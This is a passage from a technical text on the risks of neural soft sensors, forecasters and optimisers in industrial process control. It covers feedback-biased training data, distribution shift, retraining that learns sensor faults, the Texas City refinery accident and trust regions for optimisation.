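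A sine wave around a straight line is an artificial sensor, but models with many adjustable parameters can behave similarly. An article in Chemical Processing on robust inferential sensors warns that a 15th-order polynomial usually captures noise where a second-order one captures the relationship. If y is scaled to run from −1 to 1 and a polynomial estimate of order n has an error of at most ε throughout, then by a theorem of Andrey Markov, its slope can be wrong by as much as n²·ε at the edge of the range. For an error of 0.005, this is 0.02 at second order and 1.1 at 15th order. The second-order model could not upset the example loop, but the 15th-order model, with the same worst error, could have a slope of 2.1 at one end of its range.

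The article recommends models of moderate complexity and reports from several installed cases that such models can work reliably 20–25% outside the range of their training data. It also advises averaging several models, which helps reduce errors in slope too, provided the models don't all wiggle in the same places. Neural networks have no order in this sense, but a network with many units and little smoothing in its training can likewise fit every point closely and be steep in between.

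### Soft sensors measured inside a loop

A direct test of these effects changes only the sensor and keeps the plant and controller the same. In *Control de caudal con un sensor virtual*, González Herbón, Rodríguez Ossorio and colleagues (2022) ran a flow control loop on an industrial pilot plant, first with the real flow meter and then with an estimate from a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier samples. Flow suits this test because a real meter is available as a reference, but plants need soft sensors most where there is no such meter. Flow is also a fast and fairly simple variable, so a good result would not show that a soft sensor would work for composition in a column.

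Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, made the same substitution in simulation. Their plant was a linear model of a boiler with three valves and a PI controller whose outputs had upper and lower limits. A recurrent network with three hidden units replaced the measurement of one boiler output. They report that the loop behaved comparably with and without the network, and they plot both responses but do not quantify the difference. Their main purpose was to prove formally that this loop is stable, which is the kind of certificate discussed later.

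The boiler test was easy. The network received the valve signals and all the plant's state variables, the full set of numbers that determine what it will do next. Real plants rarely measure all their state variables. The training data also came from the same linear equations used in the test, which contain no measurement noise. The experiment therefore shows only that a neural estimate can replace a measurement without harm when the network has nearly perfect information.

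*Neural network algorithm and its application in reactive distillation* describes an older comparison of two neural soft sensors in otherwise similar loops on a simulated distillation column. The controller that used an adaptive linear network held the composition better than the one that used another type of neural network. The review attributes this to training that continued during operation, which let the linear network follow changes in the process. The network's linearity may also have helped, since a linear estimate has the same slope everywhere at any given moment and so can't be steeper near the set-point than elsewhere.

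The most detailed numbers come from a standard simulation of a sewage works, used to compare controllers. In *Denoising Autoencoders and LSTM-Based Artificial Neural Networks Data Processing*, Pisa, Morell and colleagues (2020) controlled the dissolved oxygen in the last of its five treatment tanks. One of their two main networks predicts the oxygen level from the aeration rate, and the other calculates the aeration needed to reach a given level. Neither is strictly a soft sensor, but both depend on measurements from inside the loop, so noise and delay reach the plant through them much as they would through a soft sensor.

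With ideal sensors, the neural controller kept much closer to the set-point than the plant's ordinary PI controller did. Its total absolute deviation over the last week of a two-week run was 0.75, compared with 1.24 for the PI controller. Pisa and colleagues then gave the simulated sensors delays and random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of each sensor's maximum reading. The neural controller's total rose from 0.75 to about 1.90. It still did better than the PI controller under the same conditions, but its lead shrank by about 30 percentage points.

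The natural remedy is to retrain the networks on noisy data. After retraining, the typical error of the network that predicts oxygen rose from 0.030 to 0.043 on a normalised scale, and that of the network that calculates aeration rose from 0.045 to 0.101. The paper reports the first increase as 30% because it divides by the larger number, but relative to the original error it is 43%. Both networks still predicted far better than simpler ones trained on the same noisy data, so a reader who saw only the prediction scores might have accepted them.

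Retraining made the networks cope with noise as well as training could, but the loop lost much of its stability margin. Before retraining, the researchers could assure stability for changes as fast as one cycle in about 65 minutes, slightly faster than anything in the signals the controller received. After retraining, they could do so only for cycles of about two and a half hours or longer.

Pisa and colleagues had more success when they kept the original networks and placed another in front to clean the measurements. The best of these cleaning networks used the last four hours of readings. With it, the total deviation was on average 21% below the PI controller's, and the assured range recovered to cycles of about 84 minutes, though not to the original 65. A recurrent network cleaned the data almost as well, with a typical error only 2% higher (0.091 against 0.089), but in the loop it sometimes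 followed the set-point less closely than the PI controller did.

These results all come from simulations with the same form of noise on every sensor. Real sensors also stick, drift and fail in ways that this noise does not imitate. The comparison between networks is still informative because they were all tested on the same plant with the same noise.

### Tests of the network alone

The pumping-rig study validated its flow estimate while a controller was running, and in one test added noise to the soft sensor's inputs for about 100 seconds. But the controller regulated pressure using a pressure gauge, and the flow estimate went to a computer, where the researchers compared it with a real meter. The pump would have run the same way however wrong the estimate was. The result is good evidence about the estimate under changing conditions, but it doesn't show how a loop that depends on the estimate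 would behave. That difference could matter here, because pump speed is both the controller's output and an input to the soft sensor. If someone later used the estimate to control flow by adjusting pump speed, its errors would take the short path round the plant described above.

Others have recognised that test records are not enough, but their remedy is closer attention to the model. *Towards a machine learning operations (MLOps) soft sensor* notes that a model's performance can deteriorate rapidly in use, and proposes automated monitoring and maintenance for a network that estimates penicillin concentration. It tests the network on ten simulated batches with process deviations. Such monitoring would catch a growing bias as long as reference measurements continue, but it would not show how a controller and a fermenter respond to the estimate.

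Formal measures of robustness also leave out feedback. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a network's inputs and calculate the mean squared error of its outputs over a set of test data. They repeat this many times and find the smallest θ that the error stays below in, say, 95% of the trials. A smaller θ means a more robust network. They also plot θ against σ to show how quickly accuracy falls as the noise grows. The method needs no knowledge of the network's internals. They tested it on health statistics, medical diagnoses and images of handwritten digits. None of these has a feedback path, and the measure was not designed for one.

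The measure would barely distinguish the sine sensor from a perfect one if y itself were the noisy input. With input noise of 4ε, a perfect sensor has a mean squared error of 16ε² and the sine sensor about 16.5ε², a 3% difference that gives no indication of an unstable set-point. Very small noise works better because the change it causes in the output depends on the slope, but averaging over the whole data set still mixes places where the slope is 2 with places where it is zero. With noise of 4ε, a sensor with a slope of 2 everywhere would have an error of at least 64ε² from the noise alone. The measure can therefore detect a network that is steep throughout, but may miss one that is steep only where the plant operates.

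Engineers can check for that directly while the soft sensor is under observation and the old measurement still controls the plant. They can move the set-point by a known amount, wait for the plant to settle, and compare the change in the estimate with the change in the laboratory result. If the estimate changes by 0.4 points and the laboratory result by 0.2, the slope is 2, even if the average error is small. The step should be about as large as the deviations that matter for the product. A much smaller step may pick up harmless ripples in the soft sensor's response or be too small to distinguish from laboratory error, and a much larger one can average out a steep stretch around the set-point.

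## Training data shaped by the old controller, and plants that change afterwards

Engineers who want to train a model of a plant usually have years of records from it, but for most of that time a controller or an operator was adjusting the valves in response to the measurements. The valve positions therefore both affect the product and depend on its measured properties, and a model fitted to the records can confuse these two relationships. Even a model that separates them correctly may become inaccurate when the plant, its instruments or its controller changes.

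### The old controller in the records

Take the plant from the previous section, y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + 0.1·u(k), with a small random disturbance added at each sample. Suppose its old controller followed the rule u(k) = −2·y(k) for years, with the set-point fixed at zero. Opening the valve by one unit raises the next y by 0.1. But in the records the valve is open only when y is low, because that is when the controller opened it. Every row has y(k) = −u(k)/2, so the next value is on average

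0.9·(−u/2) + 0.1·u = −0.35·u.

The best linear prediction of the next y from the valve alone therefore has a coefficient of −0.35, although the true effect is +0.1. More data will not correct this error, and testing on held-out records will not reveal it, because the prediction is exactly as accurate on those records as the true equation. The prediction is correct while the old controller is running, but wrong when anything else moves the valve.

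Suppose engineers now use this prediction as a soft sensor, ŷ(k) = −0.35·u(k−1), in a new controller u(k) = −K·ŷ(k). The result is

u(k) = 0.35K·u(k−1),

and y has dropped out. At K = 2, the valve returns to its ordinary position, by 30% of the remaining distance at each sample, and stays there whatever the plant does. A lasting disturbance then reaches the product in full, whereas the old controller let only a third of it through. At K = 3 the factor is 1.05, so any deviation of the valve grows by 5% per sample until the valve hits its stop. With the true measurement, a controller at K = 3 would have a pole of 0.6 and be comfortably stable.

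Giving the model the measurement y as well as the valve position u does not solve the problem, because every prediction a·y + b·u with a − 2b = 0.7 fits the records equally well. The true plant (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) fits, but so does a plant on which the valve has no effect (a = 0.7, b = 0). The training method determines which of these the model learns. If the two inputs are scaled to the same size and a linear model starts from zero, gradient descent, which reduces the error in small steps, ends at 0.35·y − 0.175·u, where the valve's effect still has the wrong sign. A neural network can fit the same records in even more ways.

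Enqvist's lecture course at Linköping University, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, separates these two difficulties. Feedback correlates the valve with past noise, which biases many standard methods, and it can leave the data with too little information to determine a unique model. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), in the extreme case where noise dominates, the estimated plant approaches the negative inverse of the controller, which is −0.5 for the rule u = −2y. The −0.35 above is this number multiplied by 0.7, the fraction of a deviation that remained after one sample in the old loop.

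Not all plant records are this bad. In one of Enqvist's examples, with 10,000 samples from a loop under PI control, a model with the right plant equation but a simplified noise description was biased. A model with a more flexible noise description was accurate on the same kind of data. The set-point in that example kept changing, which moved the valve for reasons unrelated to the noise. *Closed-Loop Koopman Operator Approximation* (2023) also notes that the bias is sometimes too small in practice to justify more complex methods. The risk is greatest in a plant that has made one product at one set-point for months, because almost every valve movement was then a response to the measurement.

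### Test signals and what they cost

The classical remedy is to add a known random signal c to the valve, so that u = −2y + c. Nothing in the plant determines c, so if later values of y are correlated with it, the valve must have caused the correlation. Dividing the covariance of c(k) and y(k+1) by the covariance of c(k) and u(k) gives 0.1, the true effect. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal this way, as an instrumental variable. Adding the signal and then repeating the old fit is not enough. If c has the same variance as the disturbance, the coefficient from the valve alone only moves from −0.35 to −0.30.

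The test also disturbs the product. Suppose the disturbance has standard deviation σ at each sample and the test signal has standard deviation τ. After N samples, a least-squares fit that uses both y and u estimates the valve's effect with a standard error of σ/(τ√N). If τ = σ, reducing this error to 0.01, a tenth of the true effect, takes 10,000 samples, and the test raises the product's variance by 1%. If τ = 10σ, it takes only 100 samples, but the variance doubles during the test. If each value of y is a laboratory result that arrives every four hours, the test takes four and a half years with the smaller signal and about 17 days with the larger one.

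Because of this cost, owners often prefer to train on existing records. Himmel and colleagues point out that new experiments often require stopping production, and that bulk-chemical plants with tight margins may be unable to afford the loss. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) adds that safety can rule out running the plant without its controller. Adding a test signal does not require removing the controller.

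Planned set-point changes can provide some of the same information at less cost. Engineers can model how the product responds to the set-point, then derive the plant model from that response, provided they know the controller exactly. Enqvist warns that any error in the assumed controller, including one caused by a valve reaching its stop, makes the plant model less accurate. For neural models of nonlinear plants, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) finds that fitting from the set-point greatly reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

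### Four kinds of distribution shift

A model can also be correct when installed and become wrong later. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can arise in four ways on the methanol column, which need different responses.

**Changed feed or equipment** alters the plant. If a new feed contains some ethanol, the same temperature at the top of the column no longer means the same purity. Fouling, ageing and modifications have similar effects, so the model needs new data. *BALLAST* (2026), which describes a security system that checks control actions on a simulated copy of the plant, found that the copy needs retraining once the equipment has drifted by more than about 15%. This threshold comes from a simulation of worn actuators and may not hold for other plants.

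**Sensor drift or faults** change the model's inputs but not the plant. If a thermometer reads half a degree low, the soft sensor overestimates the purity. A technician should repair the thermometer rather than change the model.

**Operation outside the recorded range** can cause model errors even if the plant and instruments are sound. During a start-up, or a week at 120% of normal throughput, the network receives inputs for which training did not determine its output. Software can try to detect unfamiliar inputs at run time, using methods covered later.

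The new controller's actions can cause a shift even if nothing else changes. Suppose the old controller held the column's pressure constant and the new one lowers it to save energy. Lower pressure reduces boiling temperatures, so a soft sensor that infers purity from temperature reads too high. The controller then cuts the reflux, and the purity falls. On the worked plant, under a controller u = −K·y, the best prediction from the valve alone has the coefficient 0.1 − 0.9/K. This is −0.35 at K = 2 and +0.01 at K = 10, although the plant is the same. No test on old records can reveal this shift, because it begins when the new controller takes over.

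*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) lists sensor drift, feedstock changes, maintenance and "control-policy switching" as causes of slow drift in soft sensors. An operator may see the same symptom in all four cases, a growing gap between the soft sensor's estimate and the laboratory measurement. According to the paper, new sampling, analysis and retraining may take hours or days, and the biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules during that time.

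There are few measurements of how quickly soft sensors lose accuracy in running plants. The closest evidence comes from a related kind of model. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) trained a network on 2015 data from an industrial testbed to flag abnormal readings. Its performance fell sharply on data from later years. Resetting its alert thresholds with 2017 data did not restore it, which the paper takes as evidence that the testbed's configuration had changed and that the network needed retraining. The result shows that a model can become unreliable within a few years, but not how quickly a typical soft sensor would, since a testbed that researchers keep rebuilding may change faster than a refinery.

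### Forecasters with faulty inputs

Sensor faults are the easiest of these shifts to study, because software can corrupt a model's inputs without changing the true outcome. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) tested seven forecasting models this way on four sets of hourly records, covering Beijing air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and motorway traffic. Each model received 96 hours of readings and predicted the next 6 or 96 hours. The researchers injected eight faults one at a time, including drift, noise, spikes, stuck sensors and missing data, at severities from negligible to strong. The strongest drift shifted a reading by 0.75 standard deviations, and the longest stuck-sensor fault lasted all 96 hours of input. They then divided each model's mean squared error under its worst fault by its error on clean data.

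Accuracy on clean data poorly predicted accuracy under faults. On the traffic records, a transformer network called PatchTST had the lowest clean error, 0.453, but its error grew by the second-largest factor under faults. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had a clean error of 0.575 but a smaller error than PatchTST when each was tested on its worst fault. Rescaling every input window by its own mean and spread lowered the clean error on the same records by 0.063 on average, but raised the error under the worst fault by 0.071.

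No remedy worked on every dataset. Training on deliberately perturbed inputs made forecasting models less sensitive to faults on the air-quality and wind-turbine datasets but more sensitive on the traffic datasets. Averaging several models reduced errors most consistently.

None of the four datasets comes from a process plant, and Windmann and colleagues excluded lasting faults in the sensor whose value the model predicts, as well as feedback. Both matter a great deal in control. If a purity reading sticks 0.1 points below the set-point, the squared error may be tiny, but an integral controller will keep moving the valve in the same direction until the valve reaches its stop, because the reading never changes.

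### The level reading at Texas City

A lasting fault of this kind contributed to the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. Operators were in control, and no learned model was involved. The case is relevant because an instrument gave a plausible but wrong reading for hours while the true value was outside the range it could measure.

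The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes the startup of a 52 m distillation tower whose level transmitter covered only a 1.5 m span within the bottom 2.7 m. The night shift stopped filling the tower when the transmitter read 99%. The day operator restarted the feed with the outlet valve closed, because he understood that he was not to send the product to storage. The report compares the transmitter's readings with levels that investigators calculated afterwards.

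| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter's level reading fell while the liquid in the tower was rising. The transmitter was submerged by then and could no longer measure the level, and its density setting was wrong. When submerged, this type of instrument responds to the density of the liquid around it. The furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, which would explain the falling reading. The heating also expanded the liquid, which raised the true level. The operator thought a drop was normal as the tower warmed up. One high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., and a second, independent one never sounded. At 1:14 p.m.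 liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and six minutes later the vapour cloud ignited.

In this accident, an ordinary level controller would probably have opened the outlet valve and drained the tower, even though the level reading was wrong by more than 45 m at the end. The start-up procedure required the valve to be in automatic with a set-point of 50%, and the reading never fell below 78% before the valve was opened. A forecaster that extrapolated the trend would have done worse. The reading fell from 97% to 79% between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., so the forecaster would have predicted a low level.

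The flowmeters gave better evidence, showing about 130 m³ an hour entering the tower and about 27 m³ leaving it. The outflow reading was wrong, since little or nothing was leaving, but even the indicated surplus of about 100 m³ an hour would fill the transmitter's entire span in ten minutes. Subtracting outflow from inflow needs no training data and works as well at a level of 48 m as at 2 m. The CSB found that the control-room display did not present this imbalance adequately.

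The unit's past records would have been poor training data. The CSB reports that most earlier start-ups had high liquid levels in this tower, and that most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years had departed from the written procedures. A policy trained to imitate the operators would have learned to overfill the tower. The best warning about the transmitter came from operators rather than the sensor data. They had reported it as faulty, but supervisors had postponed the repair until after the start-up. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* proposes using such reports. Its software reads shift logs and maintenance records, applies a limited correction to a soft sensor, and returns to the original model if the evidence is unclear. Returning to the original model is safe only if that model does not depend on the faulty instrument.

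The level reading was one cause among many. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* attributes the disaster to failings throughout the company.

### Retraining that learns the fault

Retraining is the right response when the plant has really changed. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) describes two common retraining schedules for soft sensors, one at fixed intervals, such as daily or weekly, and one triggered when the errors grow. As a rule of thumb, the trigger can be a given percentage of deterioration relative to a recent baseline, but a slow drift can fail to set it off. If the error grows by 2% a week and is always compared with its value four weeks earlier, the measured deterioration stays at about 8%. A 10% trigger therefore never fires, although after a year the error is 2.8 times as large.

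Continuous updating avoids this delay. *Staying Alive* (Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adjusts a network each time a new measurement arrives, changing only the parameters that contribute most to the latest error. The hardest test was a simulated catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A network with 9,247 parameters predicted 31 plant variables while the process changed in one of five ways, such as a valve leak or a higher pressure drop. Each update took less than a second. The updated network was generally as accurate as one fine-tuned on batches of recent data, although the fine-tuned network was more accurate in the pressure-drop case.

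In the same study, when a sensor on the simulated cracker was faulty, the updates adjusted the network until it predicted the faulty reading. The method was working as designed, because it minimises the difference between prediction and measurement, and fitting a sensor fault reduces that difference just as fitting a change in the plant does. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for fault detection and data validation alongside updating. On the Texas City tower, the predictions of a network that estimated the level from the flows would at first have differed greatly from the transmitter's readings. Automatic updating would have removed the difference by training the network to predict a falling level as the tower filled.

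Suppose the software on the methanol column retrains the soft sensor every night against an online analyser that drifts upwards by 0.01 points a day. The two readings never differ by more than about 0.01 points, so no alarm sounds. After 30 days both read 0.3 points high, and integral action has shifted the product by the full 0.3 points. Without retraining, the soft sensor would have stayed correct, and the 0.3-point gap between the readings would have revealed the analyser's drift.

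Retraining can cause errors even when the reference is accurate. If a thermometer drifts, a soft sensor retrained on correct laboratory results learns to compensate, and its estimates stay accurate. When a technician later recalibrates the thermometer, the estimates become wrong by the amount of the compensation. Engineers therefore need to coordinate retraining with instrument maintenance.

Two inexpensive precautions help. Engineers can keep an unchanged copy of the original model running beside the updated one, so that a slow departure remains visible, and they can reserve some laboratory samples for checking only. Neither reveals whether the plant or an instrument has changed, but both give someone a reason to find out before the retrained model reaches the controller. (An attacker who can alter the records could also teach the model a false relationship on purpose, and approving a retrained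 model is a matter for process safety practice; later sections take up both.)

Automatic retraining also has the problem that its data are collected under feedback, now with the learned model in the loop. A controller that holds the plant steady produces months of records in which little changes. If the software trains only on recent data, the last start-up eventually drops out of the training set, and the model can lose accuracy on start-ups before the next one occurs. Keeping old start-up records in the set helps as long as the plant still behaves as it did then. Estimating the valve's true effect still requires set-point changes or test signals, which someone has to schedule again after each major change to the plant or its controller.

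## Forecasters and optimisers that act on their own model's errors

With forecasters and optimisers, software searches the model's predictions for the best result and tends to select one where the model is too optimistic. An error that is rare in the test records can therefore become common in operation. A soft sensor's errors, by contrast, reach the controller whether or not they make an action look attractive. Small forecast errors can also accumulate before the controller acts, because forecasts build on earlier forecasts.

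### One cycle of predictive control

An MPC program with a neural forecaster repeats four steps at every sample, starting with estimating the plant's state. In the earlier worked examples, where y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + 0.1·u(k), the state is just y. For a distillation column, the state includes the composition on every tray, which instruments rarely measure, so a neural forecaster often takes recent readings and valve positions as input instead.

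The program then predicts by giving the network the state and a candidate move. The network returns the next state, which becomes its input for the following step. Many networks work step by step like this, but some return the whole forecast at once.

Next comes the search. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, give the usual form of the problem, which is to choose moves u_0 to u_(N−1) that minimise

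F(x_N) + Σ ℓ(x_k, u_k), with x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k) and g(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0 at every step.

Here ℓ is the cost of one step, F accounts for what happens after the horizon ends, f is the forecaster, and g expresses the limits on pressure, temperature and other variables. Every term depends on f, so the program checks its limits against predicted values rather than the plant's actual behaviour.

Finally, the program applies the first move, waits for new measurements and starts again.

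A very simple version for the worked plant calculates the valve position that, if held for 20 steps, would bring y to the set-point at the twentieth. An exact forecaster gives y(20) = 0.12·y(0) + 0.88·u. Starting from y = 0 with a set-point of 1, the program moves the valve to 1.14. One sample later y is 0.114, and the same calculation gives 1.12. Both y and the valve position then approach 1.

### Errors that grow over the forecast

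Suppose the forecaster predicts each step too high by a constant e. Its second prediction starts from a value that is already wrong, so if a is the model's pole, the total error d follows d(k+1) = a·d(k) + e. After n steps it is

d(n) = e·(1 + a + … + a^(n−1)) = e·(1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a).

With a pole of 0.9, a constant error of e per step accumulates to 8.8e after 20 steps and never exceeds 10e, because the effect of each past error shrinks by 10% per step. With a pole of 1.05, which describes a plant that is unstable without control, the accumulated error is 33e after 20 steps and 209e after 50. Random errors partly cancel. If they are independent with standard deviation σ, the accumulated error after 20 steps has a standard deviation of 2.3σ for the first pole and 7.7σ for the second.

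This error persists even with new measurements at every sample. When the plant in the worked example has settled at y, an exact forecast with the valve unchanged would be y at every step, but the faulty forecaster predicts y + 8.8e for the twentieth step. The program stops adjusting the valve when that prediction equals the set-point, so the plant settles 8.8e too low. By the same argument, the plant with a pole of 1.05 settles 33e too low. An error of 0.01 points of purity per step would then leave the purity a third of a point below the set-point.

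The usual remedy is to compare each measurement with the value predicted for it one sample earlier, and to correct every step of the next forecast by the difference. This works like integral action and removes a constant error completely. But the correction is based on the error at the plant's current operating conditions, so if the error varies with those conditions, the correction may be wrong for later steps of the forecast.

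The model's pole can also differ from the plant's. The records in the previous section came from an old controller that followed u = −2y, so any model a·y + b·u with a − 2b = 0.7 predicts them one step ahead as well as the true equation does. One such model has a = 1.05 and b = 0.175. If y starts at 1 and the valve stays at zero, this model predicts that y will reach 2.65 after 20 steps, but the plant's y would fall to 0.12.

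Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, derive a similar result for a neural network called a state-space forecaster. It summarises the past in a list of numbers, its internal state, which it updates at each step. The one they study, Spacetime, has an encoder that reads the recent past and a decoder that generates the forecast by repeatedly predicting its own next input. They simplify the network to a linear one, in which the decoder's state is multiplied by the same matrix at every forecast step. The spectral radius of this matrix (the size of its largest eigenvalue) acts like the pole above. If it exceeds 1, their bound on the forecast's error grows exponentially with the horizon.

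Their analysis concerns altered inputs rather than the network's own mistakes, but an error in the decoder's state passes through the same matrix whatever its source. Their experiment used linear forecasters trained on a noisy sine wave. The worst error rose steadily as they lengthened the forecast horizon, while the decoder's spectral radius stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. A sine wave neither grows nor decays, so a good forecaster of one needs a radius close to 1. The experiment therefore shows error growth at the edge of stability and doesn't test exponential growth. It also didn't include a valve. Engineers can still use the method with little effort by calculating the spectral radius after training, before an MPC program uses the network. For a nonlinear network, they would have to repeat the calculation at several operating points.

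### Why the chosen setting disappoints

Suppose an optimiser compares 100 settings that would all earn the same profit, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The optimiser picks the setting with the highest prediction. The highest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the model overestimates the chosen setting's profit by about 2.5% on average. The average overestimate is 1.5% with 10 settings and 3.9% with 10,000, so it grows as the optimiser compares more settings. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

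Real settings differ in value, so the search is still worthwhile. If the true profits also vary with a standard deviation of 1%, the chosen setting looks 3.5% better than average but is about 1.8% better, which is half the predicted gain. Neighbouring settings also tend to share the same error, so 100 similar settings are equivalent to fewer independent ones. Ordinary test records don't show the effect because nobody selected them for their high predictions. To measure it, engineers have to compare predicted and actual results at the optimiser's chosen settings.

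The errors can be much larger where the model has no data. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer, 2021) describes a network that predicted a car engine's emissions and torque from fuel injection, engine speed and compression ratio. An optimiser used the network to find the cleanest way to drive a 25-minute trip, and its solution had negative predicted emissions. The researchers had limited each input to its range in the training data, but the optimiser chose combinations of fuel and speed that the data did not contain. When they restricted the optimiser to weighted averages of recorded points, its solutions resembled the training data.

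A prediction of negative emissions is easy to spot as an error. But an operator using the system in advisory mode would have little reason to reject a predicted yield of 94% when the plant can reach only 91%, because the prediction looks plausible.

One safeguard is to check the chosen setting with a slower, more accurate model. Wang, Tan Jerome and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure*, do this for the layout of 15 gas sensors in a car park. They use a neural network to score layouts quickly, then check the final one against detailed leak simulations. In early trials, the network's overestimates left a gap of 0.11 between predicted and simulated scores, on a scale where the best layouts scored about 0.83. Penalising layouts far from known good ones, along with other changes to the search, cut the gap to 0.017. A plant optimiser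 that issues new set-points a few times a day is more likely to have time for such a check than an MPC program that acts every minute.

### Predicted limits and the margin they need

The most profitable operating point often lies on a limit, such as the highest temperature a catalyst can stand. If the model's error is symmetric and the optimiser puts the predicted temperature exactly on the limit, the true temperature will exceed it about half the time.

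Planning for a margin below a process limit reduces the chance that a prediction error takes the plant past it. Let L be the limit, m the margin and σ the standard deviation of the prediction error, which is assumed to be normal with zero mean. If the optimiser plans for L − m, the plant stays within the limit whenever the true value exceeds the prediction by at most m. This has probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A probability of 0.95 requires m = 1.645σ. With a limit of 150 °C and a σ of 2 °C, the optimiser should plan for at most 146.7 °C.

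The margin has to grow along the forecast because the error does. If one-step errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the twentieth step needs a margin of 3.7σ when the pole is 0.9 and 12.6σ when it is 1.05. A plant with tight limits may have no room for a 12.6σ margin, in which case a shorter horizon or a better model would help more than a larger margin.

Even a correct 95% margin applies to only one step. Over 20 steps with independent errors, the chance of staying within the limit throughout is 36%. The optimiser also tends to select settings that the model wrongly predicts are within the limit, just as it tends to select settings whose profits are overestimated. Suppose the 100 most profitable settings all have true temperatures one standard deviation above the limit, with independent prediction errors. Each has only a 0.4% chance of appearing to satisfy the 1.645σ margin,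 but there is a 34% chance that at least one does, in which case the optimiser will choose a setting that exceeds the limit. A margin derived from average test errors is therefore a minimum, and engineers should check it against how often the plant crosses the limit.

### Keeping the search near the data

Yang and colleagues restricted the optimiser to weighted averages of recorded points, which make up the convex hull of the data. The hull is an example of a trust region, the part of the input space that the optimiser is allowed to search. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) compared several trust regions in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*. They took seven mathematical functions with known minima, generated ten noisy data sets of 1,000 points from each, and fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network to each data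 set. An optimiser then searched each of the 210 models for its minimum, with and without a trust region.

| Trust region | Where the optimiser may search | Share of the gap to the true minimum closed | Reduction in prediction error at the chosen point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Where random splits of the data do not quickly isolate a point | 73% | 82% |
| One-class support vector machine | Inside a learned boundary around the data | 62–64% | 75% |
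| Nearest neighbour | Within a set distance of a recorded point | 58% | 63% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Near the average, allowing for spread and correlation | 46% | 52% |
| Convex hull | Among weighted averages of recorded points | 44% | 50% |
| Principal components | Near the directions in which the data mostly vary | 21% | 23% |

The percentages compare each method with an unrestricted search. The convex hull probably does poorly because it includes empty spaces between groups of points. If a column has run either at low pressure and low reflux or at high pressure and high reflux, the hull contains everything in between, including combinations nobody has tried. It also stretches to include every outlier.

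The ranking is useful but may not carry over to plants. The models were weak. For every function, they explained on average less than 45% of the variation in test data, so an unrestricted search had large errors to exploit. The training points were also centred on the true minimum, which favours any method that stays near the data. Plant owners, however, usually buy an optimiser hoping that the best settings lie outside the range in which the plant has already run. The isolation forest was one of three methods that Shi and colleagues proposed themselves.

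A trust region can be too restrictive when the records come from a closed loop. On the worked plant, every recorded point satisfies u = −2y, so a controller that stays strictly within the data can only copy the old one. Within any trust region, the optimiser also still favours settings that look better than they are because of model error.

Yang and colleagues note that the best solution may lie far from the training data, and that finding it would mean alternating between optimising the model and evaluating the real function at the chosen point to get new data. On a running plant, each evaluation is a trial on the process. Engineers can move a set-point slightly beyond its recorded range, wait for the plant to settle, retrain the model and decide whether to go further.

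### Penalties for uncertainty and physical balances

Another approach lets the optimiser search everywhere but subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the model's prediction. The optimiser maximises the prediction minus κ·s, where s is the estimated standard deviation of the prediction error and κ sets the weight of the penalty. Engineers can estimate s from the spread of predictions across several separately trained networks, or from a Gaussian process, a model that returns an error estimate with each prediction.

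In the example of 100 equally good settings, the penalty doesn't change which one the optimiser picks, because s is the same for all of them. The penalty helps when some predictions are more accurate than others. Suppose 50 of the settings have an error of 0.5% and the other 50 an error of 2%. Without a penalty, the optimiser nearly always picks a setting from the second group, and that setting looks about 4.5% better than it is. With κ = 3, it usually picks from the first group, and the typical overestimate is about 1.1%. With κ = 2, it still picks from the second group more often than not, because the highest of 50 errors is on average 2.25 standard deviations above zero. The more settings the optimiser compares, the larger the penalty has to be.

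The method also depends on s being accurate. Networks trained on the same misleading records can make the same wrong predictions. If several linear models of the example plant start from zero and are trained on the old controller's records, they all get the same wrong sign for the valve's effect, so their disagreement and the penalty are both zero.

Physical equations limit a model's errors. The mass and energy balances in a hybrid model prevent it from predicting more product than the feed allows, and if its learned reaction rate cannot fall below zero, it can't predict negative emissions. But an optimiser can still exploit an error in the learned term. If the network overestimates the reaction rate at 180 °C, the optimiser will favour that temperature, and the balances won't correct the error because the predictions still satisfy them.

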